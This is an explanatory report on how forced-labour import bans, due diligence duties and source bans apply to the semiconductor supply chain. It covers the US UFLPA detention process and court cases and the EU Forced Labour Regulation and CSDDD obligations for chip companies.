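# Supply chain provenance laws and semiconductors: forced-labour import bans, due diligence duties and the certification of trusted chips

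## What are these laws, and how is a chip made and sold?

Supply chain provenance laws make companies responsible for where their goods come from and for the conditions in which people made them. A product's provenance is its documented origin and history, including who made it, where, and from what. The best known of these laws, which the US Congress passed in 2021, gave priority to cotton, tomatoes and polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels. Its scope also included semiconductors, or chips, because they too are made from polysilicon and because nearly every electrical product contains them. Separate national security rules apply according to which company made a chip. Both kinds of rules are relevant to trusted chips, a term that has no single legal meaning. A trusted chip is one for which somebody vouches for stated properties such as origin, authenticity or freedom from tampering.

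### What counts as forced labour

The usual definition of forced labour comes from the 1930 Forced Labour Convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the United Nations agency for labour standards. It covers work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty", where the person has not volunteered for it. Researchers who follow the ILO's survey handbook, *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024), look for the threat and the lack of consent at the same point in time. Low pay or dangerous conditions do not amount to forced labour if the worker can freely leave. Even a threat of a heavy fine or the loss of one's regular job can count as the menace of a penalty. The convention exempts five kinds of compulsory work, including purely military service and prison labour that follows a court conviction and stays under public control.

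The ILO also warns that observation alone does not reveal forced labour, since an observer cannot see whether a worker agreed to the job. A laboratory cannot detect it in silicon either. At best, a laboratory can find out where the silicon came from, and somebody must then know whether workers there are coerced.

Governments sometimes impose forced labour themselves. A second ILO convention, from 1957, forbids them to use compulsory labour for economic development or as a means of racial, social, national or religious discrimination. The ILO describes one form, the labour transfer scheme, in which members of an ethnic or religious minority must move to another area to work, under threat of a penalty and often with limits on quitting or travelling.

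UN bodies and outside researchers report such a system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Officials place Uyghurs, Kazakhs and others in jobs inside and outside the region, under programmes that the government presents as poverty relief. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, interviewed people who described checkpoints, confiscated passports and a need for official permission to travel even to the next village. Such conditions make it hard to turn down a job. The office said only that it saw "elements of coercion" in the job programmes, and Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Unconscionably Delayed UN Report Rebukes China’s False Narrative on Xinjiang* criticised it for not going further.

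Later UN statements are firmer. In January 2026, Daily Maverick reported, a group of UN experts said the coercion was in many cases so severe that it "may amount to forcible transfer and/or enslavement as a crime against humanity". A month later, the ILO's committee of experts found that compulsory labour in the region "appears to specifically target ethnic and religious minorities", according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026). The Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, also cites testimony that transfers reached a record 3.4 million by 2025. Its figures for earlier years count "person-times", so the same worker can be counted more than once. A count of transfers also does not by itself show how many people went unwillingly.

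The Chinese government rejects all of this. In October 2026, after the United States blacklisted three more Chinese entities, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegation a "lie of the century", as reported in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in *China firmly opposes US blacklisting of Chinese firms* (2026) said that there is no forced labour in China and that people of all ethnic groups in Xinjiang enjoy freedom and equality in employment.

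Independent checking has become harder. The Coalition reports that two State Council decrees of March and April 2026 restrict supply-chain investigations inside China unless the state approves them first. Even before the decrees, auditors and inspectors could do little about state-imposed forced labour. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to this the United States' decision to ban imports from a whole region and put the burden of proof on importers.

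### Three kinds of law

Import and market bans apply to products. If anybody used forced labour to make a product, or anything in it, officials keep it out or take it off sale. The leading example is the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), which became law in December 2021 and took effect in June 2022. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 already banned imports made with forced labour. The UFLPA added a rebuttable presumption, a legal rule that treats something as true until the affected party proves otherwise. Customs officers now presume forced labour in all goods "mined, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part" in Xinjiang (Enos, *Strengthening Implementation of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*). They also presume it in goods from companies on the UFLPA Entity List, which is separate from the Commerce Department's better-known Entity List for export controls.

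The words "in part" matter for electronics because they extend the presumption from a raw material to everything made with it. The EU adopted its own ban, the Forced Labour Regulation, in 2024, and it applies from December 2027. It covers goods on sale inside the EU as well as imports, and does not single out any region.

A due diligence law regulates a company's conduct. Due diligence is a continuing process of finding, preventing and remedying harm in a company's own operations and supply chain. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), adopted in 2024 and since narrowed, makes this process a legal duty for very large companies. Regulators check whether a company looked for risks and acted on what it found, so a company can comply and still sell a product that involved forced labour at an early stage of production.

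Other laws are source bans, which depend only on which company a chip comes from, regardless of how that company treats its workers. The main one for chips is Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act of December 2022. From December 2027, it bars federal agencies from buying a "covered semiconductor", meaning a chip designed, produced or provided by the Chinese companies SMIC, YMTC or CXMT, or by any company the government later designates. SMIC makes chips to other firms' designs, while YMTC and CXMT make memory chips.

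The same server can fare differently under each kind of law. Suppose its processor comes from Taiwan, its memory from CXMT, and the foil in one of its capacitors from Xinjiang. US customs officers could stop the whole server because of the capacitor. The memory would rule it out for a federal buyer, even if CXMT were a model employer. Nobody could tell from the server whether the company selling it has an excellent due diligence process or none at all.

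### From quartz to the finished product

The silicon in a chip comes from quartz, which is silicon dioxide. Miners dig the quartz, and a smelter heats lumps of it with coal, coke or wood chips in an electric arc furnace. The carbon removes the oxygen (SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO) and leaves metallurgical-grade silicon, about 98 to 99 per cent pure. Most of this silicon goes into aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels, with only a small share used for chips. Traders buy, blend and resell it in bulk, so it is easy to lose track of where it came from.

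Next a chemical company refines the silicon into polysilicon. It reacts ground silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid it can purify by repeated distillation. It then passes the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over hot rods on which very pure silicon grows. Chip makers need a purity of about eleven nines, or roughly one foreign atom in a hundred billion, though solar cells tolerate more impurities.

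A wafer company melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible, adds a trace of boron or phosphorus to set its electrical behaviour, and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, called an ingot. It then saws the ingot into wafers, which are discs up to 300 millimetres across in current mass production, and polishes them.

Fabrication takes hundreds of steps and often two or three months. Workers and machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, coat the wafer with thin films, print patterns on it with light, etch them, and repeat these steps until the wafer holds many identical circuits. This tier uses the widest range of materials: light-sensitive resins, acids and solvents; gases such as neon, silane and nitrogen trifluoride; and metals such as copper, tungsten, tantalum and cobalt. Many well-known chip companies, including Nvidia, own no fab and send their designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates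 chips designed by others.

The finished wafer usually goes to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company, or OSAT. The OSAT cuts the wafer into single circuits, called dies, mounts each die on a metal frame or a small substrate, connects it with fine wire or solder, seals it in resin and tests it. Large packages for servers may hold several dies, sometimes from different makers. The packaged chip then travels to a board factory, either directly or through a distributor, which stores it without altering it. The board factory solders the chip to a circuit board alongside hundreds of capacitors, resistors and connectors. Final assembly adds the casing, heat sinks, power supply and, in a phone, the battery.

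| Tier | Typical owner | Could a Xinjiang input enter here? |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Mining company, sometimes the smelter | Yes, where the mine is in Xinjiang |
| Metallurgical-grade silicon | Smelting company | Yes; the likeliest point for the chip itself |
| Polysilicon | Chemical company, such as Wacker or Hemlock | Yes, mainly through the silicon it buys |
| Ingot and wafer | Wafer company, such as Shin-Etsu or SUMCO | Carried over from the polysilicon |
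| Fabrication | Foundry, such as TSMC, or a chip company with its own fab | Carried over in the wafer; possible through metals |
| Packaging and test | OSAT, such as ASE or Amkor, or the chip company | Possible through metals |
| Distributor | Trading company, such as Arrow or Avnet | Nothing new enters |
| Circuit board | Contract manufacturer, such as Foxconn | Yes, through capacitors |
| Server or phone | Brand owner or its contractor | Yes, through aluminium and lithium |

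In the chip itself, the main forced-labour risk is in metallurgical-grade silicon, the raw material for polysilicon. CSIS, drawing on the market analysts Bernreuter Research, puts Xinjiang's share of China's output at 53 per cent and rising. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity for solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 per cent in 2021 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. But these figures describe the solar industry, and most chip-grade polysilicon comes from a handful of plants in Germany, the United States and Japan. Bernreuter thought it very likely that the three major polysilicon makers outside China had stopped buying Chinese raw material altogether by mid-2025. It is therefore plausible that some chips contain Xinjiang silicon, especially those made from Chinese polysilicon, but the solar figures cannot show how common this is.

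The link is more concrete at the circuit board, where it runs through components other than the chip. On 31 July 2026 the United States put Hunan Aihua Group, one of China's largest capacitor makers, on the UFLPA Entity List. According to *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China’s alleged forced labor* (Freifeld, 2026), the government believes that the company buys chemical foil and other materials from Xinjiang. Aihua's main product is the aluminium electrolytic capacitor, which is largely a roll of treated foil. Tianshan Aluminum Group and companies in the lithium sector were added to the list the same day. The listing is an official accusation, not a court's finding, but it triggers the presumption against any board with an Aihua capacitor on it.

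A buyer who wants to check such things is limited by which records it can see. Each company usually knows the firms it buys from and sells to, and little beyond them. A chip designer without a fab is better placed than most, because it often has contracts with both the foundry and the OSAT. But the foundry buys the wafers, the wafer company buys the polysilicon, and neither has much reason to name its suppliers to a customer who might then buy from them directly. A board factory that buys through a distributor may see only an invoice and a label.

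Records within a single factory can be very good. Huntley, in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*, distinguishes internal traceability, within one plant, from external traceability, between companies. E142, a standard from the industry association SEMI, already lets factories link an individual device to its process conditions and raw materials. The same record can link a finished part to the parts that came from suppliers. Whether the next company in the supply chain sees this record depends on what the two companies have agreed to share.

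### Provenance, traceability and chain of custody

People in the industry use these terms loosely, but one chip is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a firm in California designs a power-control chip, a foundry in Taiwan fabricates it, an OSAT in Malaysia packages it, a distributor in Singapore sells it and a factory in Mexico solders it onto a server board.

Traceability is the ability to follow a chip backwards and forwards through those steps. If a chip fails in use, engineers can work back from the board to the package and the wafer, then forward to every other board that carries a die from that wafer. Provenance is the chip's history, for example that it was designed in California and fabricated in Taiwan in a certain week, on a wafer from a certain supplier. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Lee Harrison of the design-software company Siemens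 EDA says that provenance needs a unique identifier tied to the device itself, with a database entry that links it to the place of manufacture. A number printed on the package cannot establish provenance, because anyone can copy it.

Chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held the chip at each step. Suppose the distributor runs short and fills part of the order from a broker who has no papers. The chips may be genuine, and the foundry's account of where it made them may be true, but nobody can now show that the part on the board in Mexico is the part that left Malaysia. Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions proposes to close such gaps with signed digital certificates. Each company would issue one at each hand-off, and each certificate would refer to the one before it.

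Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, SEMI's chief technology officer, told Semiconductor Engineering that no global method yet exists for tracking a chip from design to end of life, and that companies disagree about whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. Katsioulas's chain also starts with a certificate from the fab, so it omits the earlier stages of quartz, smelted silicon and polysilicon.

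## What must an importer prove under the US forced-labour ban?

When US customs officers stop a shipment on suspicion of forced labour, the importer has to reconstruct its history, often back to the mine and usually within weeks. If the goods have no link to Xinjiang or to a company on the UFLPA Entity List, records of origin are enough. Otherwise, the importer must show that nobody used forced labour at any stage of production, with evidence strong enough to make that highly probable.

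### The ban of 1930

Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bars foreign goods from entering the US if they were made "wholly or in part" by convict labour, forced labour or indentured labour under penal sanctions. It defines forced labour in almost the same words as the ILO.

For decades the ban had little effect. Congress had exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, which let in nearly all tropical products. In *The Future of Forced Labor*, Feldman (2025) counts eight bans between 1930 and the end of the 1980s, and no blocked imports from 2000 to 2015. Congress repealed the exemption in 2016. In 2020 it authorised the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, a group of federal agencies that monitors how the ban works in practice.

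Under Section 307 alone, officials must gather evidence about particular goods before they can stop them. If the information "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" forced labour, the head of the customs agency issues a withhold release order, and port officials detain the goods. If the evidence amounts to probable cause and the Secretary of Homeland Security agrees, the agency can publish a formal Finding and seize the goods. Withhold release orders can cover goods from any country. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes one issued in June 2026 against copper and copper products from a Serbian company, Serbia Zijin Copper. A circuit board containing that copper could fall under the ban even if nothing on the board came from China.

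### What the UFLPA added

For Xinjiang, the UFLPA's presumption reversed this burden, so officials no longer need evidence about the workers in a particular factory.

The task force decides which companies go on the list, by a majority vote of its member agencies. The act gives four grounds:

- The company is in Xinjiang and uses forced labour.
- It works with Xinjiang's government to recruit, move or receive forced labour, or to take Uyghurs and members of other persecuted groups out of the region.
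- It exports the products of such companies to the United States.
- It sources material from Xinjiang, or from those who work with the region's government on labour schemes such as "poverty alleviation".

The accusation against Hunan Aihua, the capacitor maker, fits the last of these. A company can therefore be listed without employing any transferred workers.

The act sets no minimum content threshold. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain* (2026) warns that even a minor input or raw material can make a whole shipment inadmissible, so a capacitor worth a few cents matters as much as the processor next to it. The act's presumption covers goods made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, but for listed companies the wording is only "produced by". Customs applies the "in part" test to both, so an importer should expect it to treat a board with a listed company's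 capacitor as covered.

The government also names high-priority sectors, where importers can expect closer scrutiny. There are now twelve: aluminium, apparel, caustic soda, copper, cotton, lithium, polyvinyl chloride (PVC), red dates, seafood, silica-based products such as polysilicon, steel, and tomatoes. An ordinary server contains at least five of these materials, counting the silicon in its chips and the PVC in its cables. The presumption also applies to goods outside these sectors if they have a link to Xinjiang or a listed entity.

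To overcome the presumption, an importer needs an exception. It must have followed the government's guidance in full, answered all of customs officials' questions, and shown by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour went into the product. In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America*, Judge Wang (2026) cites an earlier appeal ruling that such evidence must convince the decision-maker that the claim is "highly probable". This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities and somewhat lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. An exception covers only one entry (a consignment declared at the border), so the importer must prove its case again for the next shipment, even if nothing in the supply chain has changed.

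### A detention, step by step

In June 2026 U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP, or Customs) published new guidance for importers. It runs to 79 pages, according to Linklaters' *U.S. CBP Issues Comprehensive Forced Labor Enforcement Operational Guidance*, and replaces a 2022 document that covered only the UFLPA. The new guidance also covers Section 307 and a separate law on goods made by North Korean workers.

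Under the guidance, Customs sorts UFLPA cases by how sure it is that something in the goods comes from Xinjiang or a listed company. According to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), Customs suspects this link but has not confirmed it in a potential-input case, whereas in a direct-input case it has determined that the link exists.

A potential-input case normally begins with a detention notice, and the importer has 30 days to respond. According to Green Worldwide's *CBP Releases New Forced Labor Enforcement Guidance for Importers* (2026), Customs may grant up to two extensions, 90 days in total, but only if the importer asks within the first 30 days. Customs may also require a bond worth three times the value of the detained goods.

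The importer must next choose between two kinds of review. In an applicability review, it argues that the UFLPA does not apply, because nothing in the goods comes from Xinjiang or a listed company. In an exception review, it accepts that the act applies and tries to prove that there was no forced labour. The act requires clear and convincing evidence only for the exception. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's industry-specific centres handle applicability reviews, and its Forced Labor Division handles exception reviews. Importers file both kinds of request through an online portal, which the agency made mandatory on 21 January 2026.

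In a direct-input case, Customs excludes the goods from the country. The importer then has 180 days, with no extension, to export them, destroy them, or file a protest with its evidence. That is longer than the 30 days allowed for a suspected link, but Customs has already refused the goods.

Customs can release a shipment after an applicability review without deciding whether forced labour was used in its supply chain. In September 2023 it cleared a shipment for Camel Energy, a battery importer in Michigan, and told the company by email that its documents supported its claim that the shipment involved no forced labour. According to Judge Wang's opinion, Customs later corrected this in a note on file, explaining that the reviewers had not considered whether there was forced labour in the supply chain. At most, they had accepted the company's account of where the goods came from.

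Customs may also exclude goods in potential-input cases, McAllister and colleagues note, so the line between suspicion and confirmation is less firm than the two tracks suggest. Camel Energy sued over this in 2025. Yerokun (2025) reports in *CBP Faces Legal Challenge Over Exclusion Of Camel Energy's Battery Imports* that the company alleges Customs excluded two shipments on mere suspicion, withheld its evidence and did not allow the 30 days. The company also alleges that Customs never ruled on its protests, which therefore failed by default. The U.S. Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, had listed no 2026 opinion in the case as of 25 November.

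Section 307 orders follow their own timetable, and so does the North Korea law:

| Process | Trigger | What Customs does | Time to respond | What the importer tries to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFLPA, potential input | Suspected link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Detains, sometimes excludes | 30 days, with possible extensions | No link, or no forced labour |
| UFLPA, direct input | Link that Customs has determined | Excludes | 180 days | Grounds for a protest, with evidence |
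| Withhold release order | Reasonable suspicion about particular goods | Detains | Three months | Goods outside the order, or no forced labour |
| Finding | Probable cause | Seizes | 30 days | No forced labour |
| North Korea law | Work by North Korean nationals anywhere | Excludes | 180 days | No forced labour, by clear and convincing evidence |

A withhold release order is easier on the importer than the UFLPA. The importer has more time, and the regulations require "satisfactory evidence" rather than clear and convincing evidence. The importer can also export the goods and sell them elsewhere, which it cannot do after a Finding.

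### The records Customs wants

An importer cannot get a shipment released just by showing that it has a good compliance programme. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* says the agency is concerned with proof about the particular goods, and suggests this is because port officers have little time and can check an invoice more consistently than they can judge whether a company's efforts were adequate.

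Foley lists the records that importers commonly need. Purchase orders, invoices and proofs of payment show who bought what from whom. Bills of materials, production records and manufacturing flowcharts show how the inputs became the product. Bills of lading and import and export records show how the goods moved. Certificates of origin and supplier declarations can support the rest. The importer must connect these records into one unbroken account of the goods that Customs has stopped, from raw material to finished product.

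An officer can also use inventory and factory capacity records to check whether a plant could have made everything it sold. If a smelter in a low-risk country ships more metal than its furnaces can produce, some of that metal came from somewhere else.

For silica-based products, Customs may expect records that go back to the polysilicon or the quartzite, the rock that smelters use as a source of silicon. For metals, it may expect records of mining, smelting, refining, casting and finishing. It may also use isotopic testing to check whether a material's chemical make-up matches its claimed place of origin.

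McAllister and colleagues write that Customs is unlikely to be satisfied by affidavits, redacted records, untranslated documents or incomplete information about suppliers beyond the direct one. Foley's list of useful records includes affidavits, so the problem seems to be relying on them alone. A supplier's generic certificate is similarly weak because it is not tied to a transaction. General social audits are also weak evidence, unless the auditors looked specifically for signs of forced labour.

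Electronics companies guard their suppliers' names, but the importer needs those names, and documents that redact them are of little use to it. The importer can mark business secrets as confidential when it files, but it must first persuade the supplier to disclose them.

Customs also wants the evidence in searchable files, with English translations, numbered exhibits, an index and no duplicates. The format matters because an officer may have to trace one lot of metal through hundreds of pages from a dozen companies.

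### A server board with a doubtful capacitor

Suppose a factory in Mexico ships 500 server boards to Texas in the autumn of 2026. Customs detains them because it has information that the capacitors may come from Hunan Aihua. It has not confirmed this, so the boards are a potential-input case and the importer has 30 days.

The importer most urgently needs to find out who made the capacitors. The bill of materials may not show this, because board factories often approve interchangeable parts from two or three makers for the same position. The importer therefore needs the factory's record of which capacitor reels its machines used on these 500 boards.

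Say the record points to a Japanese maker. The importer can then ask for an applicability review, but proving that the capacitors are not Aihua's deals with only half of the problem. If the Japanese company bought its foil from Xinjiang, the presumption applies anyway, through the region and not the list. The file therefore has to continue past the capacitor maker:

| Record | Who holds it | What it helps to show |
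|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials and approved makers | Board factory | Whose capacitors could be on the boards |
| Reel and production records, by board serial number | Board factory | Whose capacitors are on them |
| Purchase orders, invoices, proofs of payment | Board factory and distributor | Who sold those reels |
| Shipping records and certificate of origin | Distributor and capacitor maker | Which plant the reels came from |
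| Production, inventory and capacity records | Capacitor maker | Which foil went into the lot, and whether the plant could have made it |
| Rolling, refining and smelting records | Foil maker and aluminium producer | Where the aluminium came from |

If these records are consistent, the importer has a good case for release of the goods. A single undocumented purchase from a broker would ruin that case, even if the other records were complete.

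If the reels did come from Aihua, an applicability review would fail and the importer would have to seek an exception. It would need evidence about the workers as well as the materials, both from Aihua and from whoever made its foil. If the foil came from Xinjiang, the importer would have to show that the people who made it took their jobs freely, which would be very hard to prove because of state-run labour programmes and restrictions on investigations. The exception also covers the entire board, so evidence about the capacitors alone would not be enough.

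Most importers in this position would probably do better to send the boards back to Mexico, have the factory replace the capacitors and ship them again as a new entry. If Customs itself had confirmed the Aihua link, it would have excluded the boards from the start, and the importer would have had 180 days to export them, destroy them or file a protest.

### The arithmetic of a complete file

McAllister and colleagues warn that in an exception request, a gap for even one supplier can undermine the whole submission. This makes long supply chains surprisingly fragile. Suppose a board has 40 suppliers, counting those further back, and each is 95 per cent likely to provide a full file. If the suppliers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 40 files are complete is

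0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13 per cent.

On average, two files will be missing. Better suppliers help, but even if each delivers its file 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a full set is only 67 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the importer would need each supplier to deliver 99.7 per cent of the time.

Suppliers do not fail independently, because a single Chinese decree or one uncooperative distributor can hold back several files at once. If failures cluster, the chance of a complete set is higher than 13 per cent, because the same average number of missing files falls on fewer shipments. But the gaps will then tend to occur in the places that interest Customs most.

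An applicability review can be much less demanding if Customs has doubts about only one part. In the example, the capacitor's supply chain has four companies behind the board factory: the distributor, the capacitor maker, the foil maker and the aluminium producer. If each has a 95 per cent chance of providing a complete file, the chance that all four do is 81 per cent. An importer therefore has a strong reason to show that the act does not apply, if the facts allow it, before considering an exception.

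### Why importers prepare before they ship

An importer can improve these odds by collecting the files before the goods reach a port. Thirty days is little time to get records from companies that have never heard of the importer and have no obligation to it. Many importers therefore need contracts that require their direct suppliers to pass on records and to make their own suppliers agree to do the same.

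US law requires importers to use "reasonable care". Under new customs guidance, quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, this includes checking for forced labour. An importer that fails to use reasonable care can face civil penalties, which depend on whether it was negligent, grossly negligent or fraudulent. In one case study in the guidance, an importer notices a possible Xinjiang source and stages a mock detention to see how quickly it can assemble the documents.

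Customs gives priority in its reviews to members of the trade compliance branch of CTPAT, its programme for trusted traders. It also gives them advance notice of a possible hold and 48 hours' notice of any new withhold release order or Finding. An importer that reports a violation before Customs discovers it may get a lower penalty.

Even after releasing goods at the port, customs can demand that the importer return them, and an importer that fails to do so may owe three times their declared value. For a company that has already installed the boards in customers' servers, this could be worse than the original detention.

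### What it takes to list a company

An importer bears a heavy burden of proof when a board contains a part from a listed company. The government needs much less evidence to list the company.

The main case concerns Ninestar, a Chinese printer maker that the task force listed in June 2023. The published notice did little more than repeat the words of the act. Ninestar went to court without first asking the task force to take it off the list, and the U.S. Court of International Trade let the case proceed. Feldman explains that Judge Gary Katzmann saw no point in making a company contest, within the agency, a decision that the agency had not explained to it.

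Ninestar won on that point, but in February 2024 Katzmann refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. He held that the task force needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that a company meets the criteria, and he found enough support in a memorandum the government had filed during the lawsuit. According to the memorandum, Ninestar had used an agency to bring Uyghur workers out of Xinjiang to its factories. The memorandum relied on an informant and on supporting documents from the Chinese government, Ninestar and the press.

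Ninestar has had limited access to this evidence. In July 2024 Katzmann (2024) granted part of its request to unseal and unredact the record, but ordered its lawyers to destroy their copies of certain government documents. The court then paused the case while the task force considered a request for removal. According to Trade Law Daily, Ninestar told the court in June 2025 that this process was neither fair nor transparent. As of 25 November 2026, the U.S. Court of International Trade listed no opinion in the case for that year. The "reasonable cause" standard thus comes from a ruling on a preliminary injunction, although Judge Wang accepted it in the Camel Group case.

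The government must give at least some facts to support a Section 307 Finding. In *Kingtom Aluminio S.R.L. v. United States*, Judge Reif (2025) threw out a Finding against a Dominican aluminium company because Customs had published only a bare conclusion and blacked out most of the record. Reif contrasted this with the Ninestar memorandum, which had briefly described what Ninestar had allegedly done. The court sent the Finding back to Customs to explain or reconsider, and did not decide whether Kingtom had used forced labour.

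It is much harder for a company to get off the list than for the government to add it. The task force listed Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker and the parent of Camel Energy, in August 2023. Its evidence was a university report and a Chinese county's 2017 social media post, which named the company among those that received workers at a "handover ceremony". Camel Group replied with employee lists, corporate records and affidavits, and pointed out that the programme had ended in 2019. The task force refused to remove it, citing later recruitment events in the same county.

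In August 2026 Judge Wang ruled that a company in this position must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it does not meet the criteria or no longer meets them. Wang reasoned that an importer already has to meet this standard for a single shipment, so it would be odd to hold a whole company to a lower one. Wang also held that past releases of Camel's goods were not conclusive, because a shipment can be free of forced labour while the company works with Xinjiang's government in other ways.

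The court found that the task force had not applied the right standard to Camel Group. It gave the task force until 28 September, 45 days, to reconsider, but left the company on the list in the meantime. The court's list of opinions shows no further opinion in the case by late November. When Feldman reviewed the system in 2025, the task force had not yet removed any company from the list.

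## What does EU law require of chip companies?

From 14 December 2027, the EU's Forced Labour Regulation will ban the sale of any chip, or any product containing one, if any part of it was made with forced labour. From 26 July 2029, the due diligence directive (CSDDD) will also require the largest companies to look for forced labour and other abuses in their supply chains and act on what they find. Neither law presumes that goods from a particular region are made with forced labour, as American law does for Xinjiang.

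### Which companies the CSDDD covers

The EU cut back the directive in February 2026. The amended text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It also covers non-EU companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU, regardless of how many people they employ. A parent company counts its whole group towards these thresholds. A company is covered only if it meets them in two consecutive financial years.

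| Company | Where it is incorporated | Approximate sales in 2025 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | €32.7 billion | Yes |
| Infineon | Germany | €14.7 billion | Yes |
| NXP | Netherlands | $12.3 billion | Yes |
| STMicroelectronics | Netherlands | $11.8 billion | Yes |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $122 billion | Uncertain |
| Nvidia | United States | $216 billion (year to January 2026) | Very probably |
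| Siltronic | Germany | Under €1.5 billion | No |

The first four companies each employ tens of thousands of people, so they pass both tests easily. A Dutch regulator will supervise three of them, because EU companies are supervised in the country where they have their registered office. The three include STMicroelectronics, although it runs its business from Switzerland.

TSMC would cross the threshold if about 1.4 per cent of its sales counted as EU sales. It attributes a few per cent of its sales to customers headquartered in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which looks like enough. But many of the wafers that European chip companies order go straight to packaging plants in Asia, and the directive defines turnover by reference to a company's accounting rules and does not settle where a sale takes place. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden plans to employ only about 2,000 people, so it would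 not qualify by itself.

Nvidia's EU sales are similarly hard to count, because it sells many AI chips to server makers in Asia, and a chip that ends up in a Frankfurt data centre may appear in its accounts as a sale to Taiwan. Still, Nvidia would reach the threshold with only about 0.8 per cent of its sales in the EU, and it would be surprising if it fell short.

### The steps of due diligence

The directive sets out a cycle of work. A company must:

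- write a due diligence policy and a code of conduct, after consulting its employees, and review the policy at least every two years;
- identify harm that is happening or could happen, and rank it by severity and likelihood if it cannot deal with everything at once;
- prevent that harm or bring it to an end;
- provide a remedy where it caused the harm, alone or jointly;
- consult affected workers and communities at certain stages;
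- run a complaints procedure that affected people, trade unions and campaign groups can use;
- check at least every five years whether its measures work;
- publish an annual statement, unless EU reporting rules already apply to it.

Under the directive, harm includes forced labour (defined in the ILO's words), child labour, dangerous working conditions and some kinds of environmental damage.

Prevention mostly works through contracts. If a chip company learns that a smelter several tiers back may be using coerced workers, it should ask its direct supplier to promise to follow the chip company's code of conduct and to get the same promise from companies further back. It must then verify those promises, perhaps through an independent auditor. It may also have to change its own purchasing practices, for instance if its prices or deadlines contribute to the problem.

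If none of this works, the company must stop signing new contracts with the business partner and suspend the existing relationship where the law governing the contract allows it. Either step would be drastic if the partner were the wafer company whose supply chain contains the smelter, because there are few wafer makers. The company need not suspend the relationship if doing so would cause manifestly worse harm than the abuse.

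The company can also keep buying from a supplier without risking a fine as long as it can reasonably expect an improvement plan to succeed. That makes sense for a factory that confiscates passports, because its managers can give them back. A plan seems unlikely to succeed where the state organises the forced labour, because the factory does not control the policy.

### Looking past the direct supplier

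The chip maker's due diligence duty extends to companies with which it has no contract. A "business partner" can be any company whose operations relate to the chip maker's products, including a quartz mine or a smelter. But the law does not require the chip maker to investigate all of them.

The company starts with a scoping exercise to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It may use only "reasonably available information", which generally rules out sending questions to suppliers at this stage, according to the recitals of the amending act, *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The company then carries out an in-depth assessment of the areas it has identified.

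For a chip company, the first stage could be desk work, because published research already points to risks in metallurgical-grade silicon from Xinjiang and in minerals from conflict areas, for which the EU has separate rules. The second stage would focus on where the company's polysilicon suppliers buy their silicon. If the company considers several areas equally risky, it may begin with those that involve its direct suppliers, so it could examine a packaging plant it knows well before a smelter it has never dealt with.

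Even in the in-depth assessment, a company may ask a business partner only for information that it needs. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company must first see whether it can reasonably get the information elsewhere. The EU wanted to stop large companies from overloading small suppliers with questionnaires, but the threshold is high enough to cover Siltronic, one of the world's largest makers of silicon wafers. A customer could still ask Siltronic which polysilicon went into its wafers, since there is rarely another way to find out.

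Under the directive, suppliers may refuse to reveal trade secrets, but this right does not cover the identity of direct or indirect business partners when the customer needs it and can justify the request. This could make it harder for a wafer company to keep the name of its polysilicon source from a chip maker.

The law makes an exception for classified information and for anything that would put a state's essential security interests at risk. The wording is not limited to EU states, so a Chinese supplier might invoke the exception, citing the 2026 decrees on supply-chain investigations. It is unclear whether a European regulator would accept that argument.

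### What happens after the chip is sold

The directive covers much less of a chip maker's dealings with customers than with suppliers. Downstream, it covers only distribution, transport and storage by other companies for or on behalf of the chip maker. It does not cover the use of the product, so if a police force puts a company's processors into a surveillance system, or an army puts them into a missile, the CSDDD does not require the company to find out or to do anything about it.

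The directive also exempts the distribution, transport and storage of export-controlled products once a government has authorised their export. This affects advanced chips and some of ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. The exemption leaves decisions about such sales to the licensing authorities, whose main concern is security.

### Fines, lawsuits and dates

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 26 July 2028 and apply it from 26 July 2029. The duty to publish annual statements begins with financial years starting in 2030. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must issue its main practical guidelines by July 2027, two years before the directive applies to companies.

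Regulators will be able to demand information from companies, inspect them and order them to change their conduct. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is €360 million for a company with a turnover of €12 billion. Regulators must publish their penalty decisions and keep them public for at least five years.

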